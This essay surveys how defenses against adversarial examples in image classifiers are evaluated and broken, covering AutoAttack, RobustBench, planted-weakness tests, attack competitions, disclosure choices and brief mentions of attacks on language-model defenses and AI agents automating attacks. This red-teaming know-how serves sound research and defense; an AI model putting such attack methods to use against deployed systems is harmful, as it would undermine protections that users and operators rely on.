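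In one comparison, DEEPSEC's test design made a weaker attack look more effective than a stronger one. Against adversarial training, a one-step attack succeeded 39% of the time, and a stronger version that takes many steps succeeded only 16.3% of the time. But DEEPSEC counted only the images that had already fooled the undefended model. The one-step attack had 134 of these out of 1,000, so 39% is about 52 images, while the stronger attack fooled 163 images out of the full 1,000.

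Carlini complained, among other things, that DEEPSEC was unfair to defenders who had carefully stated a threat model. Its developers had tested adversarial training against kinds of change it was never meant to withstand, and at distortions three to six times larger than usual on CIFAR-10. Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared.

### A rebuttal that was half right

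Attackers also make mistakes. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) broke *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense that processes an image at several resolutions. Its first version, published in November 2024, incorrectly reported robust accuracy close to zero, and the researchers had to correct it. Fort (2025) explains the errors in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

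The attackers meant to change no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. Their attack ran for up to twenty rounds, and the code enforced this limit correctly within each round. But it measured the limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the changes accumulated. Fort, who had designed the defense with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reran the code and measured changes of about 16 steps after the second round, 24 after the third and 31 after the fourth. After twenty rounds they could reach 160. From the sixteenth round onward, the attack could have turned any image solid gray, and succeeding with changes that large doesn't show whether a defense is robust.

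Fort found the bug because he couldn't reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes. He then read the attackers' code in their private repository. Jie Zhang, the break's first author, agreed with him by email on December 10, less than three weeks after the paper came out. Two days later Florian Tramèr, another of the attackers, wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

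The correction raised the defense's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from near zero to 14%, still well below the 48% it had scored against standard attacks. Fort objects that the attackers had used a quick demonstration model from a public notebook. He built a stronger one using all 54 layers of the underlying network and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which he calls preliminary. This doesn't contradict the attackers' 14%, since the two figures are for different models. It is also an upper bound that Fort obtained by attacking his own defense, and bounds obtained this way have often been too high.

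Fort also argues that an attack sometimes changes the right answer for an image. Researchers limit the size of the changes to prevent this. A picture of a house altered by at most 8 steps per pixel is supposed to still be a picture of a house, and a model that says "road" is supposed to be wrong. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled his stronger model and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people also called the house a road and the sea a mountain. If this happens often, the usual measure counts some reasonable answers as errors, and the defense is better than its score.

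Two images are very little evidence, especially when someone chose them to support an argument. The list of options may have led people to the wrong answer, and CIFAR images are so small that people can struggle to recognize even unaltered ones. A proper test would use many images, show some people the originals and others the altered versions, and compare their mistakes. It would also need a rule for images people disagree on.

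### Which answers an agreement would have changed

A prior agreement would probably have changed nothing for the thirteen defenses, because the designers had stated their claims fully enough to test, the attackers stayed within those claims, and nearly everyone accepted the outcome.

A very short agreement could have made the most difference for SABRE. If the designers had named a single version of the code as the defense before Carlini began, his first break would have settled whether that version worked, and the rounding step would have belonged to a new defense with a new claim. They could have agreed to this without discussing his attack. For the honeypot defense, the useful agreement would have been to plan a second round of attack, so that readers would know whether the amended version could survive one.

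The DEEPSEC dispute was partly about what a word meant, much like Latham and Erez's disagreement over assigned goals. If Carlini and the developers had agreed on a definition of "white-box" before the study, the developers would have had to run different attacks or draw narrower conclusions. But agreeing on a definition would not have exposed the faulty code. To catch such errors, Carlini advised comparing new implementations with existing ones that work.

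The bug in the attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* is similar. Both sides had accepted the limit of 8 steps, and the attackers exceeded it without noticing. A few lines of code to subtract the original images from the altered ones and find the largest difference would have caught the bug, without any negotiation.

Fort and his critics can't settle whether altered images also confuse people by trading examples, because both sides can always find more pictures that support them. To make progress, they would have to agree on how to choose the images and whom to ask, and decide in advance how often people must share the model's mistake before it no longer counts as one.

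## Evaluation rules agreed in advance

Attackers and defenders rarely agree on how to test a particular defense, but they have agreed on some general rules for testing. A few of these are only advice, while others determine who wins a competition.

### A checklist from both sides

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues made a checklist of the mistakes they had seen in evaluations of defenses. The group of nine had worked on both attacks and defenses. Nicholas Carlini had broken defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot had helped invent. He and Anish Athalye had broken thermometer encoding, which Ian Goodfellow had helped invent. All four co-wrote the checklist, as did Aleksander Mądry, whose form of adversarial training is one of the few defenses to have held up. The group posted the source text online and invited other researchers to improve it.

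The group included each item on the checklist because it knew of several broken defenses whose flaws that check would have revealed. Many items compare two attacks when evaluators already know which should succeed more often. An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step. An attack that uses the model's gradient should do better than one that doesn't, and better than 10,000 tries with random noise. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, since a rise would mean the original search stopped too early.

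On these points, people who build defenses and people who break them did agree beforehand on what a result would mean. For instance, they all treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. But they agreed only on when to distrust an evaluation. Carlini and colleagues use the first item on the list to warn against following it mindlessly, and they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some useless defenses would pass every check, and they point out that Mądry's defense, one of the strongest, fails at least one.

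Nobody has to follow it at all. SABRE's published results failed one of its basic checks, and a leading conference still accepted the paper.

Researchers still cite the checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as background to the popularity of AutoAttack, a standard package of diverse attacks that automatically checks whether its searches have finished. But the checklist also calls for attacks adapted to the defense, which a standard package can't provide.

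### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. The first two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. One maximizes the ordinary classification error. The other uses a margin between the model's scores that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number, so a network can't stop it just by inflating its scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need a gradient.

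Croce and Hein fixed all the settings of their attacks, so evaluators can't tune them badly. But defenders can tune a model to stop these particular attacks.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, dealt with this problem partly by restricting which models could enter. Its standard test is AutoAttack. A model must have a usable gradient, always give the same answer to the same image, and not run an optimization while classifying. These rules exclude thermometer encoding and the defense that randomly resizes images. Croce and colleagues argue that the features these rules exclude usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking and plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

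The organizers also fix the threat model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, the main ranking allows changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel. To enter, defenders must have a public paper and hand over the trained model, and the organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model using the defenders' own figures, marked as unverified.

AutoAttack also includes a warning, based on one of the checklist's comparisons, that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added it because of a model whose designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy to 7.4%.

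Anyone may submit a result from a stronger attack, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy found. In 2021, such results lowered the scores of the top three models in the CIFAR-10 ranking by no more than 0.06 points, and all three results came from the defenders' own papers.

One outside attack changed the order of the CIFAR-100 ranking. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best known attack. The second was the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which had raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.78%. An adaptive attack using a smooth substitute gradient, the technique that had defeated thermometer encoding, then reduced that figure to 42.25%, below the original network's. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would have looked like an improvement of about two points.

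*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard. *Adversarial Frontiers* also criticizes testing at a single perturbation size, because evaluators can mistake an attack's failure at that size for robustness.

Some researchers run only part of the standard test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, which it considered ineffective against its models. Its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. It tested every model the same way, so comparisons within the paper are fair. But its figures aren't directly comparable with the RobustBench ranking, because half a point is more than the gap between the top two models on CIFAR-100.

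### Attacks that AutoAttack missed

AutoAttack works well on the models RobustBench accepts, but it can badly overestimate the robustness of others. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, using a program that assembles an attack for each defense from techniques experts had used.

The program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers and replacing steps that have no usable gradient with smooth substitutes. It then tries different attacks, settings and quantities to maximize, starting with 100 images and keeping the most promising quarter of the candidates each time it adds more images. When it has found the best attack, it searches for another to use on the images where the first one failed, and it normally stops after three attacks. The final images count only if they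 also fool the original model.

Yao and colleagues compared their program with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. To make the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack substitute gradients too, since its gradient-based attacks would otherwise have failed on some models. For ten defenses, their program found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images, and for the other 14 the two were about equally strong. The table shows some of the results.

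| Defense | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the program's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five top models from RobustBench | 57.14% to 62.80% | 57.16% to 62.79% |
| A RobustBench model with random rotation added | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| A defense that transforms the input image (Guo and colleagues) | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| A defense with a detector (Stutz and colleagues), three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% |
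| The same defense, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% |

The two largest gains needed more computing. The 50.8-point gain against the detector took eight attacks instead of three. The 47.2-point gain took 38 hours of attack time, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack, and fell to 1.4 points under the normal time limit. At normal settings, the program therefore beat AutoAttack by at least three points on nine defenses, and its largest gain was 38.1 points.

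For the five top RobustBench models, the two results never differed by more than 0.08 points. This is reassuring, but the program's attacks on these models were all variations on AutoAttack's, so a new kind of attack might still do better. The large gains came against defenses with random elements, detectors or obscured gradients. RobustBench's rules would exclude several of these defenses, so Yao and colleagues' results support those rules and also show AutoAttack's limits.

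Human experts still did better in some cases. Against one defense with a detector, the program reduced robust accuracy to 3.07%, but a hand-designed attack had already reduced it to zero. Yao and colleagues expect people to keep inventing new kinds of attack and the program to automate much of the trial and error.

### Checking whether an attack could have succeeded

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed planting a weakness in the model and seeing whether the attack finds it, to check whether a failed attack could have succeeded. The honeypot defense had also planted a weakness, but to trap attackers rather than to test an attack.

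They start with a clean image $x_c$ and make copies with small random changes, all well within the permitted distance $\varepsilon$. They also make at least one copy that lies exactly at distance $\varepsilon$. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and call this part $f^*$. They then train a new last layer $g$ to answer 0 for the clean image and its slightly altered copies, and 1 for the copy at the limit. The modified model is

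$$h(x) = g\big(f^*(x)\big)$$

If $g$ separates the two groups perfectly, $h$ must have an adversarial example, because the copy at the limit is a permitted alteration that changes the answer. The evaluation skips any image for which no such $g$ exists.

The evaluator now runs the original attack on $h$. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack does, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

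A failed attack is stronger evidence that no adversarial example exists when the attack has a higher score. Suppose there is an even chance that an adversarial example exists for some image. If an attack that would find it 4% of the time fails, the chance that one exists only drops to 49%. If the attack would have found it 95% of the time, the chance drops to just under 5%. This calculation assumes that real adversarial examples are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can guarantee.

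Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Attackers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses involved, but not the other two.

One of the two had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and its designers' attack scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the reason and found a bug that made the model behave differently during the attack. After they fixed it and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

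The other defense used a detector. To test an attack on this kind of defense, Zimmermann and colleagues plant an adversarial example that the detector misses, then repeat the test with one that it catches. The attack has to find both kinds, which it can do reliably only if it accounts for the detector. The designers' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it ignored the detector. A new attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

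Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the designers had attacked the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so their attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because the modified model always classifies its clean image correctly. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

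The test can also be too hard. Improved attacks on four of the 13 defenses scored below 0.95 even though they had drastically reduced robust accuracy. One was an attack on the honeypot defense, and Zimmermann and colleagues think its imperfect score may mean that a stronger attack exists. Evaluators can adjust how hard the weakness is to find, and Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the result with that of random changes. This leaves some choice to the person running the test, who is often the defender.

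A critic can use a low score to discredit an evaluation without breaking the defense, because a low score means the defender's attack missed a weakness known to be there. A high score is necessary for trusting the evaluation, but it doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a related project that ranks attacks instead of defenses. It runs many attacks on the same models and scores each by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks. This shows which attacks are weaker than the others, but it can't reveal adversarial examples that all of them miss.

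### Competitions

A competition can give outsiders a reason to try hard to break a defense. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, ran for the NIPS conference in 2017. The paper presents it as something between a mathematical proof and a test by the defense's own designers, because independent teams built the attacks and both sides wanted to win.

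Teams submitted 107 defenses, 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong answer and 65 meant to cause a specific one. The organizers ran all of them on 5,000 secret images. They limited the change to each pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, choosing the limit at random for each batch, and reduced any larger change to that limit. The attackers couldn't query the defenses, so they had to produce images likely to fool a model they had never seen.

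The organizers scored each defense by its average accuracy over all the attacks. Afterward they also computed its lowest accuracy against any single attack. The table gives both figures for some of the defenses, from the results in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
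| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |

If the organizers had ranked each defense by its score against its worst attack, the defense in 24th place would have won, and TSAIL's high-level guided denoiser would have finished far below it. Even this score is higher than it would have been if the organizers had picked the worst attack for each image, because they picked one for all the images together.

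The entrants had accepted a scoring rule that rewarded average performance. It was a fair way to pick a winner, but most robustness claims are about worst-case performance.

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge let attackers query the models. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) argues that generic adversarial examples are much easier to resist than attacks aimed at a particular model. Each attack could submit up to 1,000 inputs per test image and see the model's answers, but not its confidence or gradients. A model had to treat each image independently and always give the same answer to the same input.

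The challenge set no limit on the size of the changes. Instead, the organizers measured how large a change the best attacks needed:

$$\mathrm{ModelScore}_m = \underset{s \in S}{\mathrm{median}}\ \min_{a \in A_5} d\big(s, \hat{s}_a(s,m)\big)$$

For each image, the organizers took the smallest change that any of the five leading attacks had used to fool the model. The model's score was the median size of these changes over all images, so a higher score meant a more robust model. Because the organizers took the minimum for each image separately, a model couldn't make up for a weakness against one attack by resisting the others. Every few weeks they chose a new top five on each side, and entrants could revise their submissions in response. Finalists had to release their code.

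*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, chosen from about 2,000 submissions. The average change needed to fool the winning model was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. The method, a variant of adversarial training, has lasted much better than the 2017 winner. Croce and colleagues list it with Mądry's among the widely accepted defenses that have survived many thorough evaluations. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by the team that came second in one of the attack tracks, reports that most of the winning models used adversarial training and that denoisers were notably absent.

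This may mean that letting attackers query the models produced a better winner, though two competitions are too few to be sure. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries is much weaker than one with full access. The evidence that the 2018 winner is robust in the white-box setting comes from later attacks on it, not from the challenge.

Competitions can also speed up research after they end. The 2017 competition required entrants to publish their code. A contest the following year used almost the same rules. *CAAD 2018* (2018), by the team that won both of that contest's attack tracks, explains that entrants could build directly on the earlier solutions.

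In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest for attacks on language models, the contestants also knew in advance what would count as success. But the organizers were attackers themselves and took the defenses from published papers, whereas in the 2017 contest the defenders entered their own models and competed for a prize too.

### Open invitations to attack

Defenders can also publish a model and invite anyone to attack it, with no deadline. Mądry and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and kept a public ranking of the attacks. Croce and colleagues report that by 2021 the best attack lowered the model's robust accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. When many people have attacked a model and new attacks barely lower its accuracy further, the remaining accuracy is more believable, though it is still only an upper bound on the model's true robust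 accuracy. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become too specialized to this model and one other, because researchers had tested so many attacks on them.

Few defenses attract that much attention. RobustML, a website that collected robustness claims along with outside evaluations, depended entirely on volunteers. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution but say evaluations came in too rarely to give a full picture of the field. This is one reason they run AutoAttack on every model before inviting stronger attacks. Otherwise, a defender whose model nobody has attacked can look as successful as one whose model has survived dozens of attempts.

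### How these rules compare with adversarial collaboration

The table sets these arrangements beside the rules that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman proposed for psychologists.

| Arrangement | Do both sides design the test? | Is the meaning of a result fixed beforehand? | Who runs the test? | Can either side try again? | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes | Each side states how it would interpret an unwelcome result | Often an arbiter | Yes, each may propose another experiment | Both sides together |
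| 2019 checklist | They wrote the general advice together, but not the test of each defense | Only for signs of a faulty evaluation | The defender | Yes | The defender |
| RobustBench | No, the organizers do | Yes, the lowest accuracy found is the score | The organizers, then anyone | Yes, at any time | The organizers |
| Planted weakness | No | A score below 0.95 discredits the evaluation | Anyone with the model and the attack | Yes, with a better attack | Whoever runs it |
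| 2017 competition | No, the organizers do | Yes, for the ranking | The organizers | In three practice rounds | The organizers and several leading teams together |
| 2018 challenge | No, the organizers do | Yes, for the ranking | The organizers | Yes, until the deadline | Several teams in their own papers |
| Open invitation | No, the defender sets the terms | Yes, if the claim is complete | Anyone | Yes, at any time | Often the attacker |

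Organizers of rankings and competitions do much of an arbiter's work. They hold the secret images, enforce the limits and keep either side from changing its entry after seeing the final test. Unlike Hertwig and Kahneman, who negotiated the terms of their own collaboration, participants don't negotiate terms for each defense, so organizers can do this work for a hundred defenses at once.

The 2017 competition came closest to producing a joint publication, since its organizers wrote the final paper with the leading attack and defense teams. Lower-ranked teams were not included, so the paper did not bring together the winners and losers of a dispute. The entrants also had not said in advance what they would conclude about their methods if they lost.

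A defense can rank first and still be vulnerable to attackers who know about it. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defenses like TSAIL's denoiser had failed against such attackers, but someone who saw only its winning score of 95.3% could easily have overestimated its robustness.

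## Why attackers and defenders seldom work together

An attacker doesn't need the defender's consent to refute a robustness claim, but the two could still choose to cooperate. It is hard to establish why they seldom do. Nobody seems to have asked attackers and defenders why they don't test defenses together, and most of the evidence consists of individual cases and the testimony of a few researchers, above all Nicholas Carlini. Existing surveys cover other topics. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and how much such attacks worried them. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) reviews what researchers in the field wrote about the social impact of their own papers. Isch and colleagues asked about working with an opponent, but none of the projects they listed concerned robustness.

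Attackers and defenders probably seldom work together partly for reasons unrelated to machine learning. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that scholars usually criticize research after it is finished, and that supporters of conflicting theories rarely design studies together. Of the explanations specific to robustness research, two fit the known cases best: attacking alone takes little effort, and attackers seldom have a rival theory to test.

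### The cost of a joint test

An attack on released code can take a few hours. Carlini broke the honeypot defense in two and a half hours. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that breaking a defense published at a leading security conference in 2024 took him "an hour or 2". He first calls that defense abnormally easy to break, then adds that maybe it wasn't.

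A joint study takes much longer to arrange. The psychologists who tested their theories of working memory together limited the project to three laboratories. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, more teams would have made it harder to communicate and agree on experiments, and would have raised the cost of an already expensive project, making it less likely to be funded.

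But an attack takes only hours if the attacker is experienced and the code works, and often it doesn't. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a project on automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code from 211 papers on defenses. They got only 46 to run, despite spending a few hours on each failure. Most of the trouble came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and they stress that such a failure doesn't mean a paper is wrong. Several designers helped them get a defense running, which suggests that a little cooperation can save an attacker a lot of time.

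If an expert can find a fatal flaw in an afternoon, a defender has a strong reason to ask for an attack before publishing. The honeypot team did this and was able to repair its defense in time. How quickly attacks can be done explains why attackers don't want to spend years on a joint study, but it doesn't explain why so few defenders seem to ask for an early attack.

### A shortage of attackers

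One possible reason is that defenders have few attackers to ask. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) writes that he has coauthored more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than everyone else combined. In the later interview, he narrows the claim, saying it is probably true if you count only defenses for image classifiers, count each broken defense rather than each paper, and stop at about the year before.

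*AutoAdvExBench* cites five works that together broke more than thirty published defenses. Four of them, which Carlini wrote or co-wrote, broke 25, and the fifth, by other researchers, broke nine. Carlini's own team chose the list and it is far from complete, but it is consistent with his claim.

Carlini and colleagues were left with 211 papers after searching for defenses that had public code and differed from one another. An attacker with that many defenses to test could not design a joint test with every defender. Even at one month of negotiation per defense, the tests would take more than 17 years.

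Attackers have become more common, though. Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution that few people did this work five years earlier, that many do now, and that he no longer considers himself uniquely good at it. If a shortage of attackers were the main obstacle, joint tests should have become more common too. There is no count of these tests, but Nasr and colleagues took the twelve language model defenses they attacked in 2025 from published papers, even though more than 500 people entered their contest.

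Publishing incentives also discourage collaboration. Carlini and colleagues write that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Attackers therefore look for a mistake that many defenses share and publish eight, ten or thirteen breaks at once. Designing thirteen tests jointly would mean thirteen negotiations. Researchers do still write up single breaks, including those of the honeypot defense and SABRE. Defenders also have little to gain from collaborating because, as Carlini says in the interview, nobody accepts a paper that presents an idea and then reports that it doesn't work.

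### The value of an independent attacker

Security researchers also have a principled reason to keep the two jobs apart. Carlini thinks people who have spent six months trying to make something work find it very hard to start wanting to break it. Many companies therefore have red teams, employees whose job is to attack the company's own systems. Carlini similarly says that people trust AES, a standard cipher, because researchers everywhere have tried to break it for 20 years and largely failed.

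Attackers can be independent and still cooperate with defenders. They need to want the attack to succeed, but they can talk to the defender first. A red team, for example, works for the same employer as the people whose systems it attacks. Some scientists use red teams too, asking colleagues to look for errors while a study is still under way. Two of the people who attacked the twelve language-model defenses had helped to create or popularize defenses they broke.

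### When to publish a flaw

Attackers must also decide how long to wait before making a flaw public. Carlini argues that the wait should depend mainly on whether anyone can patch the flaw. If developers can fix a website for all its users at once, an attacker should give them time, because publishing early would only help criminals. If no patch can undo the exposure, waiting lets more people rely on something broken. For example, someone who has downloaded encrypted files can decrypt them once the cipher is broken, even if everyone else has switched to a better one.

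He illustrates the rule with his own decisions:

| Flaw | What waiting could achieve | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT revealed some of its training data | OpenAI could change the service | Gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing |
| Attackers could buy expired web domains and plant images in training sets | The datasets' owners could add checks | Told the owners, who added checks before he published |
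| Schemes for encrypting private training data failed | Nothing for data already released | Published as soon as possible |
| Forgers could remove Glaze's protection | Nothing for pictures already posted | Sent the designers a draft to check, but did not wait for a fix |
| Outsiders could change students' enrollment at Berkeley | The repair was simple, but the system's builders had left | Kept quiet for four years |

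The choice between disclosing an attack and waiting seems to depend about as much on whether users can act on a warning as on whether developers can patch the system during a delay. In the Berkeley case, Carlini kept quiet partly because students had to use the system, so a warning would not have helped them. Artists, however, can stop posting pictures once they learn that Glaze is weak.

There is a case for giving designers time before publishing an attack, even when it is too late to protect old pictures. Publication can add to the damage by teaching the attack to forgers who might never have found it. Carlini can reply that others often find the same flaw. Another group independently discovered his method for stealing part of a language model and published it a week after he did.

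New pictures are a harder problem, because Glaze's designers were able to strengthen the program. Suppose artists post 1,000 protected pictures a week and a better version takes four weeks to build. If the attackers wait, 4,000 more pictures go online with protection the attackers know is weak. If they publish at once, artists who hear about the attack can hold their work back, but those who don't will face better-informed forgers. For a tool like Glaze, Carlini's argument is therefore strongest when artists hear the news quickly and a fix takes a long time.

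Designers also need time to check the attack for bugs, like the one in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Carlini accepts this reason for early contact, so he sent the Glaze team a draft. A short period for checking errors seems worthwhile even if no repair is possible.

This gives attackers a good reason to refuse a years-long joint study of a defense that people already depend on, but it explains much less about ordinary academic defenses. Carlini recalls that hardly anyone was using machine-learning models in 2018, so he and his coauthors told the designers and published. Waiting would have endangered nobody, but they still didn't run a joint test with the designers.

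### Attackers without a rival theory

In an adversarial collaboration in psychology, each side brings a theory that makes predictions. An attacker in robustness research usually claims only that a defense doesn't work, and one altered image can show that, so the two sides may have nothing further to test.

Some researchers also work on both attacks and defenses, so they would not represent either side in a negotiation. Aleksander Mądry and his students, for example, are known both for adversarial training, one of the few defenses to have lasted, and for projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack that researchers routinely use against other defenses.

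If this explanation is right, researchers should cooperate more when they disagree about a theory. A dispute in 2019 offers a test. That May, Andrew Ilyas, Mądry and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise partly because models rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help to identify what is in a picture. They called these patterns non-robust features. Many researchers had thought of adversarial examples as the result of quirks in a trained model.

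Their main experiment started with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image until a classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a cat might still look like a cat to a person, but it was now labelled "deer". A new classifier trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures recognized unaltered images better than chance. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained something useful about real deer.

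### The Distill discussion

Distill, an online machine-learning journal, invited researchers to comment on the paper. The editor Chris Olah ran the exchange, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) published as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. It contains six comments, each with a reply from the original team, and lists everyone involved as an author in alphabetical order. Some commenters spent weeks repeating experiments and running new ones. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had doubted the results but independently reproduced the main experiment.

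The sharpest disagreement came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The usual attack changes an image $x$ so that a classifier $f$ gives a chosen wrong answer $y_{\text{targ}}$. Nakkiran added a second goal, that ten other classifiers $f_i$ should still give the right answer $y$. His attack minimized

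$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the error and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over the ten. A pattern that really helped to identify deer should sway those classifiers too, so the second term discourages such patterns. The table compares the two attacks when each pixel may change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
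| Fools the classifier it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered, relabelled ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Guessing would give 10% in the last row. The 23.7% confirms the original finding. The 2.5% is below chance because the new classifier learned from the visible picture, so it classified cats as deer, matching its training labels. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples contain useful features and others are just bugs, depending on how an attacker finds them.

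He also built a toy problem with no hidden patterns to exploit. A classifier had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. A large network that had memorized the training set, wrong labels included, failed on almost every test image after a change of just 0.01.

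In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone causes them, and promised to clarify this in their paper. They maintained their main point, that fixing bugs won't remove adversarial examples as long as some come from useful features. Their reply to Nakkiran's comment did not answer his further objection that their definition of a non-robust feature was so broad that every dataset has such features.

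Like an adversarial collaboration, the exchange had a neutral organizer, new experiments by skeptics and a joint publication. Engstrom and colleagues report that some commenters changed their views as they ran experiments, sometimes more than once. But the commenters started work after the paper came out, and the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what any result would mean.

The Distill discussion supports the idea that theoretical disputes encourage cooperation, but it is a single case, and an editor's invitation may have mattered more than the subject. Distill's editors had wanted to run such a discussion for several years, and chose a paper that was already attracting intense interest. No one in the discussion had a defense of their own at stake. Isch and colleagues found that adversarial collaborations mostly come about by chance, and suggest that journals could identify disputes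 and assemble the teams. The dispute over Stanislav Fort's claim that altered images also mislead people is theoretical too, but it has led to no joint study.

### Careers and personal friction

Breaking someone's work can cause bad feeling. Carlini wrote *Why I attack* after learning that Ben Zhao, whose group built Glaze, had questioned his motives on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Yet Zhao's group had shared the honeypot code with him four years earlier, so the friction may result from the breaks rather than be the reason the two sides work separately. Most designers whose defenses Carlini and his coauthors broke in 2020 simply acknowledged the attacks.

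Junior researchers may have more to fear from collaborating. One participant told Isch and colleagues that an adversarial collaboration was nerve-racking at first because the person who proposed it was about ten times more accomplished. A doctoral student might feel the same about inviting a famous attacker to test a first defense, but there is no evidence on how common this fear is.

### What automation changes

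AI agents can now do some of an attacker's work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit. A program can check the result by measuring the model's accuracy on the altered images. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. They used 51 real implementations and 24 course exercises that implement the same kinds of defense in short, tidy code.

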